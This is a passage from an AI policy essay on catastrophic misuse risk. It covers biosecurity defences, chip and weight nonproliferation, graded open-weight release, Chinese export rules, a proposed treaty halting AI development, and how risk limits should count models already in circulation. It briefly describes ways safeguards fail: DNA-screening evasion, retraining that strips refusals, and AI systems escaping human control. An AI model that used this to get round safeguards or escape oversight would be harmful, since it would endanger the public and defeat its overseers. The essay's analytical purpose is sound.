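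To delay misuse, he proposes universal synthesis screening, liability for laboratories whose work could cause a catastrophe, and an international ban on experiments that would identify which viruses can start pandemics. The ban would keep a recipe from reaching everyone at once, because attackers cannot copy a discovery nobody has made. He relies on untargeted sequencing to detect threats, and on respirators for every essential worker and germicidal lights in shared buildings to defend against them.

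GCSP's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), a follow-up from Esvelt's circle, explains why all three parts are necessary. In a "wildfire" pandemic, the disease spreads so fast and kills so many that essential workers stop coming to work. Stocks of respirators matter most in this case, because everyone notices the outbreak. In a "stealth" pandemic, the pathogen infects much of the population before it causes serious illness, as HIV could have done if it had spread more easily. Sequencing matters most here, because stockpiled respirators are useless against a disease that nobody has noticed.

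In Esvelt's strategy, delay provides time for the other two parts, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. His forecast about tens of thousands of capable people is a judgment. Novices' weak results in the laboratory do not refute it, because it concerns trained scientists. Much of the plan would be worthwhile even if the forecast were wrong by a factor of ten, because natural pandemics will continue.

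### Attackers who know the defences

A competent attacker would look for an agent that known countermeasures do not cover. Vaccines, drugs and databases of dangerous sequences are vulnerable to this because they depend on particular biological features, which an attacker might alter. Respirators and filters, by contrast, stop particles whatever the particles carry, and ultraviolet light damages genetic material and proteins, which every virus has. These physical defences are therefore the better investment against unknown agents, although they do little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects, or against diseases of crops.

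Screening is more vulnerable than it was when Esvelt wrote. Monrad and colleagues report that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces make screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless developers improve them. They are funding the screening of shorter sequences but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust. 王 quotes Gronvall's objection that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Screening is best understood as a filter that stops less skilled attackers and gives the police some warning of the rest.

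### Paying for defences between pandemics

Biological defences need funding even in years without a major outbreak. In 2006, California began to buy mobile hospitals, ventilators and about 50 million N95 respirators. It stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011 to save around $6 million a year, and had little of the stock left in 2020. In August 2025, less than three years after the end of the COVID-19 emergency, the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines are among the fastest to design for a new virus.

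Lapses like these add a lot to the long-run risk. If a country kept up the defences in the example for only half of all years, its average hazard would be 0.03% a year, and five-sixths of that would come from the years without them. Cleaner air has the best chance of keeping its funding when budgets are cut, since it could also reduce ordinary colds and influenza, which cost employers and schools money every winter. A stockpile of respirators has no such benefit in a year without an outbreak, and someone has to replace it before it expires.

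## Can governance stop the spread, or only delay it?

Patches, respirators and vaccines take time to put in place, so they work best if a dangerous capability stays scarce in the meantime. The fifth premise of the floor argument is that governance cannot stop a capability from spreading or take it back afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, sets out a detailed plan for keeping dangerous capabilities scarce.

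Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of *nonproliferation*, the policy of stopping the spread of weapons or the means to make them. Governments would treat high-end AI chips like enriched uranium, which they already track and restrict. They would track every chip and stop smugglers from supplying terrorists and small hostile states. AI companies would guard the weights of their most capable models and add safeguards to their products so that attackers could not get help from them.

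Toner replies that AI differs from uranium because the resources needed for a fixed capability keep falling. She imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors only have to watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that controls on AI misuse would likewise become more invasive and less effective as the number of people to watch grew.

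She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns the best models of the day, for example how many companies can build the largest computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Chip controls suit frontier targets because frontier training needs a huge number of chips, but she considers them useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

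Toner still supports limited measures that delay the spread of a capability, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private. She accepts that adaptation could fail too, if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. She doesn't extend her argument to loss of control, because society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

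Toner, like Hendrycks and colleagues, wants to delay the spread of dangerous models to give policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner takes them to want to stop the spread indefinitely, but their chapter on the subject ends by calling nonproliferation "not a permanent solution". The two sides mainly disagree about how much effort to put into controlling access and how long to keep it up.

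Delay can permanently lower a hazard floor, but only if defenders use the time to prepare. In the earlier model of new capabilities, defenders remove a fifth of the existing hazard each year and the total settles at 0.05%. If every capability spread two years later and defenders did nothing meanwhile, that total would not change. If they worked at their usual pace, they would remove 36% of each capability's hazard before it spread, and the total would settle at 0.032%. With a five-year delay, it would settle at 0.016%. These reductions require that every new capability be delayed and that defenders know what to prepare for. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as well as slower releases.

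### Chips and compute thresholds

The United States already restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues would add a licence for each sale, notice of every resale, more inspectors, and software that lets a chip check its own location. A chip can measure how long signals take to reach it from several known places, which locates it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is accurate enough to show that the chip has left the country, but not whose building it is in.

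Such controls can last a long time at the frontier. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a handful of factories make almost all high-end AI chips, and new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of more powerful AI.

Governments also use *compute thresholds*, which limit rules to models trained with more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the focus on compute by citing a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance. That correlation shows that larger training runs produce better models, but the compute needed for a particular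 ability could still fall over time.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today. If only algorithms improve, the number of the same chips needed for the same ability falls like this:

| Annual fall in compute needed | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4,400 | 2,000 | 880 | 390 |
| 3-fold | 1,100 | 120 | 14 | 2 |
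| 6-fold | 280 | 8 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

At the threefold rate, inspectors who start by watching large data centres have to find clusters of 14 chips within six years. The 1.5-fold rate is closer to what small developers seem to gain without large training budgets, and it would give governments well over a decade. Better chips would shorten the time in every row, as would *distributed training*, which splits one training run between many small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but expects competent developers to get around the traffic monitoring.

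The table covers only training. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Once someone publishes the weights, a regulator who wants to prevent misuse has to watch every cluster that can run them.

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organisation RAND, tested how far current controls fall short. Puri collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then used real cases to estimate the computing power needed for campaigns of fraud, disinformation, voice cloning and deepfakes. Ten of Nvidia's older V100 chips, which US export rules did not cover, would provide more computing power than even the highest estimates. They cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

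Lowering the thresholds would not solve this. Puri measured typical scientific and business workloads, such as predicting protein shapes and training recommendation systems, and each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop those campaigns would therefore also block the legitimate workloads.

Puri's evidence supports Toner's prediction for fraud, but fraud is not a catastrophe, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can run fraud campaigns successfully. Compute controls could still limit attacks that become more dangerous with scale, such as automated drone swarms, but they would do little about a pathogen that takes only a small amount of computing to design.

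### Guarding closed models

Protecting a model's weights prevents the spread of only that model. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend strict limits on which employees can reach the weights, background checks, and government tests of each company's defences. These measures are meant to protect against terrorists and against employees who might publish a model for ideological reasons. Protection against a superpower's spies seems implausible to them because it could take years and would mean removing many foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies.

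They think public release could be more dangerous than theft by a rival power, because terrorists could then use the model too. But a thief can also publish what he steals. Even the largest open models fit on an ordinary portable drive. Normal training leaves many copies on different machines, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

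Safeguards on a model that a company runs itself can be fairly strong. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around them before anyone succeeded. They would let companies give verified biologists the sensitive information they need, to keep the models useful for science. They also want to make developers partly liable if someone uses their model to cause serious harm, so that companies have a reason to keep improving their safeguards.

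Neither measure keeps a capability scarce once another developer publishes an equally capable model. If the lag in hacking capability stays as short as it has been, even perfect security at the leading companies delays the spread by less than a year. It also puts defenders at a disadvantage, because in Commey's model determined adversaries may find a substitute sooner than a small hospital does.

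### Should developers release weights by degrees?

Open models have large benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company, and a small business can adapt one without fearing that its supplier will raise prices or withdraw the service. Researchers can study how open models work inside. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Many of the new contributors were in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

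The economic value of open weights is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues mention an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run. That figure covers all open-source software, so it only suggests that open models are valuable too.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose a graded system. Developers would test each model against specific threats before release. They could publish the weights of most models as they do now. They would let only approved researchers download a riskier model with clear scientific value, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share data. Others could use the model in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment for experimenting without receiving the weights. Developers would not release a model at all if none of these options were safe.

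Approved downloads are much weaker than sandboxes, because one leak makes the model public. If 1,000 researchers each had a copy with a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63%. A sandbox avoids this problem, but its users lose the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive.

Developers can also try to make the published weights themselves safer, for example by removing documents on dangerous subjects from the training data so that the model never learns them. In tests, this protection has generally survived further training better than learned refusals, which users can remove easily. But someone who has the missing documents can give them to the model or train it on them. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because the ability to find software flaws comes largely from ordinary knowledge of programming.

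Other methods are meant to make a model resist harmful retraining, to erase selected knowledge after training, or to encrypt the weights so that only authorised users can change them. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but at an early stage. Researchers have often defeated such protections with forms of retraining that the designers did not test. Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident when they adapt a model to a new task.

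Nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so if a protection fails after three years, it fails permanently for that model. The delay may still have given defenders three years to prepare.

### The least cautious developer sets the date

A capability becomes available to everyone when the first developer publishes the weights of a model that has it, even if the others withhold theirs. If ten companies can build such a model and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding the weights, the chance that all ten withhold them is 35%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance that all ten do is 90%.

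Different standards already produce this problem. In 2025, Anthropic added protections to its closed model Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 at about the same time, and Özcan and colleagues point out that it scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of capability. General scores are a poor measure of a model's ability to help with weapons, but there was no common test to settle whether R1 was safe to publish.

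Coordination is easier while few developers can publish models near the frontier. Most of the leading open-weight developers are in China, so one government has a lot of influence over how far open models lag behind the frontier. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that he also demanded security and controllability in that speech.

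Three months later, on 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 technologies that would need a licence. Companies have had to register exports of all 40 since the day of the announcement, while the government prepares the final list.

According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), 23 of the 40 technologies in the proposal concern AI. The thresholds for large models include 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a top-ten place in relevant world rankings. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and online interfaces. Chinese ministries took comments on the proposal until 15 November.

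The ranking threshold is a frontier target in Toner's sense. If it applies to a model's current rank, a company could publish the weights once ten better models had appeared, even though the model would be as dangerous as before. The rule would then delay the spread of each capability without preventing it. The limits on compute and parameters do not move with the frontier, but more efficient training would let developers reach the same capability while staying under those limits. ChinaTalk also finds it unclear what counts as exporting a model, since a model is not a physical product.

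Chinese companies have also become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their new models. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

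DeepSeek now says it may withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area, unless its analysis finds a margin of safety. DeepSeek would do that analysis itself, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how strict the policy is. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, which reported the policy, also cites a count by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that found published safety test results for only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

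These changes could lengthen the lag considerably, but they don't amount to a ban. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is allowing open model releases for now while making clear that it can stop them. Models that people have already downloaded, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, would remain available under any of these rules.

The United States has been more supportive of open weights. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's reporting rules for advanced AI developers in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models that July. In the same month, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American rule that specifically governed the release of open models. Restraint in 2026 has come largely from companies. For example, Anthropic limited its release of Mythos Preview, and Reflection AI tested Beam.

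If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, American ones such as Reflection AI could therefore still determine when a capability becomes public. An agreement between the two countries would cover both groups. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist, and they think both countries have a selfish reason to agree to it, since a terrorist with such a model would threaten them both. The United States had a similar reason to help Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed, because a loose bomb would have threatened everyone.

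### Halting new capabilities at the source

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty mainly aims to prevent *superintelligence*, AI that greatly outperforms people at every mental task, from being built until researchers know how to control it.

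The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Both limits are low, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper one. Owners would have to move any cluster into a monitored facility if it had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

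Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. But if algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, the same result would need a ninth of the compute two years later. The same cluster could then achieve it in under seven months, without anyone monitoring it.

Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and protected whistleblowers. If the ban slowed progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the ninefold gain would take 12 years instead of two. An alternative in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is to stop making new AI chips, which might delay dangerous AI by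 decades even without a research ban.

Unlike the other measures, a halt would stop new dangerous capabilities from adding to the floor each year. But the treaty would not remove models that people have already downloaded. Ten H200 chips can hold the weights of Kimi K3, and they have about the same computing power as ten H100s, which is below the limit of 16 H100s.

The timing of a halt therefore matters. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. These include training a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it, because nobody could verify that it had been deleted. He sees no reliable way to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now.

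Defence would be a less burdensome answer if it worked, but Scher and colleagues doubt that it would. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour attackers. Even where defenders eventually win, they may face a dangerous period first, as the backlog of software repairs suggests. A permanent advantage for biological attackers is less certain, because respirators and cleaner air work against any airborne pathogen.

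A halt would also weaken one kind of defence. If closed models stopped improving while open models kept improving up to the treaty's limits, software developers would lose some of their lead over attackers who use older models.

The largest obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such a treaty, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Secret projects could end even a global agreement, and they would become more tempting as chips and methods improved.

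### The case for much stronger policing

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if none of these measures were enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. One of his hypothetical examples is a nuclear explosive that anyone could make at home from common materials.

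Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that some would use a destructive technology even if doing so would badly harm them.

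This is close to the floor argument's premises about motives and governance, applied to any technology. If everybody can get a black ball and one person in millions will use it, ordinary policing fails because it mostly acts after a crime. Bostrom considers slowing dangerous research and changing people's motives, but thinks extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global government would give more general protection. As an extreme thought experiment, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers who can intervene within minutes. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true.

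Such a system would do harm even if nobody abused it. People who know that officials may be watching are less likely to criticise the government, speak to a journalist or organise a strike. Everyone would suffer this harm in order to stop a very small number of attackers.

The system's operators might also use it to stay in power forever. A permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe, so the system might replace one floor under annual risk with another. If it removed a 0.05% annual risk of attack but created a 0.05% annual risk of permanent tyranny, the total risk would not change.

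Screening everyone for plotters might not work well either. Suppose one in a million of the world's 8 billion people, or 8,000, is planning a catastrophe. A system that detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter. It would still miss 80 plotters, and more if a government exempted its own weapons laboratories.

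Bostrom's strongest reply is that his argument is conditional. Many people would accept a severe loss of freedom if the alternative were the near-certain destruction of civilization. But nothing AI is known to have made possible so far is nearly as dangerous as the homemade nuclear explosive he imagines. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear uplift, and attackers still need materials. Screening orders for synthetic DNA requires monitoring a few hundred suppliers and their customers instead of the whole population. The present evidence therefore supports controls of that kind much more strongly than universal surveillance.

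Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that acting early could help avoid mass surveillance later. If algorithms kept improving, they warn, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments might want to monitor them. The researchers doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case. Monitoring a few hundred data centres now would intrude on far fewer people. But it would prevent later pressure to monitor home computers only if the restrictions on research held for as long as the danger lasted, which Scher and colleagues expect could be decades.

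## How should a risk limit count a hazard that no developer controls?

Any hazard from the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded will remain even if Moonshot never trains another model. A regulator that has promised to cap the total risk from AI must therefore decide whose share of the cap should include the hazard from old models. If nobody's does, every developer can stay under its limit while the total keeps growing. If today's frontier developers' shares include it, they have to lower their own risk to offset a hazard that they cannot reduce and may not have created.

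No regulator or developer seems to keep such an account. Most developers' policies don't express risk as an amount that could be included in one.

### What developers' policies limit now

A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood or severity of harm, while a *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticised company policies for having no well-defined risk tolerance and no quantitative assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that each developer define the maximum risk it will accept, with a safety margin in case dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly.

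Capability thresholds are easier to test, but nobody can add them up. If five companies each publish a model that can help a novice make a known weapon, all five models have crossed the same threshold. The hazard could be five times as high as after one release, or almost the same.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, sorts models into capability tiers. OpenAI then judges whether each model's remaining risk after safeguards is acceptable. The framework's rules for accepting risk do not limit the total risk across several models or several years.

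Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to an account. Under the July 2026 version, the company publishes a report every three to six months on the absolute risk remaining from each threat and on the overall risk. But the policy sets no numerical limit and does not add up risk across years.

### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess it for open-weight models. The assessor describes a specific threat, estimates how large the risk would be without open models, and examines existing defences. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the open model adds, judges how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

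This comparison keeps people from blaming a model for information that any search engine provides. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the size of the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

How much an open model adds depends on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a related policy brief that suggests comparing open models with either closed models or pre-existing technologies. An open model that is as good as a closed one may add a lot to the technology of 2020, but compared with the closed model, it adds only what users can do without a company's supervision.

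Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think marginal risk is usually the right measure for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates, such as rogue AI systems. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They add that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own.

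### Clauses about rivals

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks treated their competitors' models as part of the baseline. The table gives the framework versions reviewed for the brief in October 2025, except for Anthropic, where it gives the newer policy.

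| Developer and version | How other developers' models can matter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
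| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond current tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It may justify going ahead partly by its small share of the total risk, under extra conditions |

Meta's wording has the odd consequence that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because either could enable the scenario without the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test.

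The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). To invoke it, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

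According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

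Under the current policy, if Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

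### Ten small additions

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.02 percentage points to the annual hazard. Ten developers each publish a model that raises the hazard by 0.01 points from its level just before the release. All ten releases pass, but together they add 0.1 points, five times the limit for one release, and the rule would still allow an eleventh.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises undetected. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

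A fixed baseline prevents the problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. With a pre-AI baseline, the first two releases in the example would use up the 0.02 points and the third would fail.

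OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines for some of their capability thresholds. OpenAI judges how much a model helps novices make weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines keep a model from looking harmless just because similar ones exist. But they only help the companies decide which safeguards a model needs, and they don't limit how many models can cross the threshold.

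A fixed baseline can also seem unfair. The third developer in the example fails because of what the first two did, even though its model is no more dangerous than theirs.

### What does refusing a release achieve?

Blocking a release prevents little risk if attackers can use a substitute. Suppose a model would add a constant 0.01% a year to catastrophic risk, and another developer will publish an equally capable one six months later anyway. Blocking the first release avoids only 0.005 percentage points of cumulative risk. Over a century, the model's hazard adds up to 1%, 200 times what blocking the release would prevent.

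This argument works for a single release but fails when ten developers use it at once. If ten open models are perfect substitutes, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero even though together they create the whole hazard. Koessler and colleagues warn that if thresholds take into account the systems that competitors are expected to build, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

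Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

Substitutes are also rarely perfect. Refusing a release leaves misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the other model, can switch easily and gain nothing from using the two together. If 70% of attackers would switch and the rest would give up, refusing a release that adds 0.01% a year to the risk would still prevent 0.003% a year.

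Other kinds of harm depend much less on whether a substitute exists. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who use unsafe models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the chance that at least one escapes. The argument from substitutes is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse of a capability that anyone can already download, and weakest for loss of control.

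Developers may also misjudge their rivals. A company often can't see which safeguards a competitor uses, and it has a commercial incentive to conclude that those safeguards are weak.

### Four ways to count the hazard

A regulator could count the hazard from old models in at least four ways. These are illustrations, not proposals from the literature on risk thresholds. Their numbers use the earlier example of a 2% total and a background hazard of 0.05% a year.

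| Method | Who bears the burden | What someone must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charge each release for its whole future hazard | The developer that publishes, and people who would have used a refused model | How fast the hazard will shrink over decades |
| Reserve part of the total for old models | All frontier developers, including those that never publish weights | The background hazard over the whole period |
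| Set separate limits for developers and for the aggregate | Developers for their own systems, governments for the rest | Both amounts, and which hazards belong to whom |
| Use a fixed horizon or admit a positive floor | The public, including people who live after the horizon | The hazard within the horizon, or the lowest level that defenders can reach |

### Charging a release for its whole future

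If a release adds a hazard a in its first year, and better defences shrink that hazard by a fraction s every year, the release adds a total hazard of a/s over its lifetime. This is the first-year hazard multiplied by Eubanks's years at risk, which here equal 1/s.

Suppose a release adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe in its first year, and that this added risk shrinks by 10% a year. Over all years it adds up to 0.1%, ten times the first-year figure, so a 2% limit on total risk would allow 20 such releases. If the added risk never shrinks, it adds up to 1% over a century and has no finite total.

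| Annual shrinkage | Cost over 10 years | Cost over a century | Cost over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.045% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.065% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 0.080% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.096% | 0.63% | 1% |
| None | 0.10% | 1% | No limit |

The ten-year risk totals differ by little more than a factor of two, but the lifetime totals range from 0.05% to infinity. Most of the risk counted against the limit therefore depends on what happens long after the release, which is also the hardest part to predict.

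A regulator who looked only at the first year would miss that a release's remaining hazard can later exceed a falling risk ceiling. Under a ceiling that starts at 1% and halves every year, a release that adds 0.01% in year 1 uses a hundredth of that year's allowance. Even if its hazard shrinks by 10% a year, it exceeds that year's whole ceiling by year 9.

A lifetime charge gives developers a reason to wait until defenders are ready, or to offer a model only through a service they can monitor. If defences reduced the hazard by 10% a year during a five-year delay, the lifetime charge would fall from 0.1% to 0.059%. The charge also gives developers a reason to make optimistic forecasts, since claiming that the hazard will shrink by 20% a year instead of 10% halves it. Someone other than the developer should therefore make the estimate.

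That estimate would be difficult for anyone to make. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into mapping how a hazard leads to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each pathway. For a lifetime charge, an assessor would have to do both for decades into the future, when attackers and defenders will have new tools.

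When ten developers make equivalent releases, it is harder to decide how much of the hazard to count against each one's limit. If the regulator counts the hazard only against the first to publish, each developer has a reason to let another go first. If the regulator counts the hazard in full against all ten, it counts the same hazard ten times. If the regulator divides the hazard equally, the first developer can't know its share when it publishes, because it doesn't know how many others will follow.

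### Reserving part of the total for old models

A charge on new releases doesn't cover the models people downloaded before the rule existed. A regulator could set aside part of the 2% total for them. Over 30 years, a background hazard of 0.05% a year uses up 1.5 percentage points of that total and leaves 0.5 for frontier developers. If the developers' annual ceiling still halves every year, it has to start at 0.25% instead of 1%.

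American regulators do something similar for polluted rivers. They divide the amount of a pollutant that a river can safely receive among permitted factories and sewage works, sources such as farm runoff and natural background, and a margin of safety. But they can measure the pollutant in the water, and no one can measure a small hazard of catastrophe that way.

The reserve gives a publisher little reason to hold back. If ten equal developers share what remains of the total, one that publishes a dangerous model bears only a tenth of the resulting reduction, and the others bear the rest. Careful developers would gain a reason to support restrictions on publication, but their own restraint could not refill the reserve. If the background hazard turned out to be 0.07% a year, it would add up to 2.1% over 30 years, exceeding the 2% total even if the regulator closed every frontier developer.

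### Separate limits for developers and for everyone

The usual international limit on the public's radiation exposure from regulated activities is one millisievert a year. This excludes natural background radiation, which averages more than twice as much. A regulator could likewise limit only the risk that each AI developer controls, while the government separately commits to keeping the risk from all sources below, say, 0.1% a year.

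Under this arrangement, old models would never prevent a careful developer from complying. The government would have a reason to pay for software repairs, DNA screening and cleaner air, since these could lower the part of the aggregate that no developer controls. It would also need a plan for what to do if the aggregate exceeded its limit, because suspending new releases would stop the aggregate from growing but would not reduce it.

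The weakness is that developers could shift a hazard from their own account to the government's by publishing a model. A company close to its limit might improve its record by publishing the model that brought it there. To prevent this, the regulator could keep counting the lifetime hazard of whatever developers publish against their limits. Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone, because counting published models against developers discourages new additions, and the aggregate limit covers what has already spread.

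Anthropic's policy similarly separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Neither part sets a numerical limit, and nobody is responsible for the aggregate risk. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Shared thresholds would weaken the case for relaxing safeguards when a rival does, but they would not cover the hazard from models that are already public.

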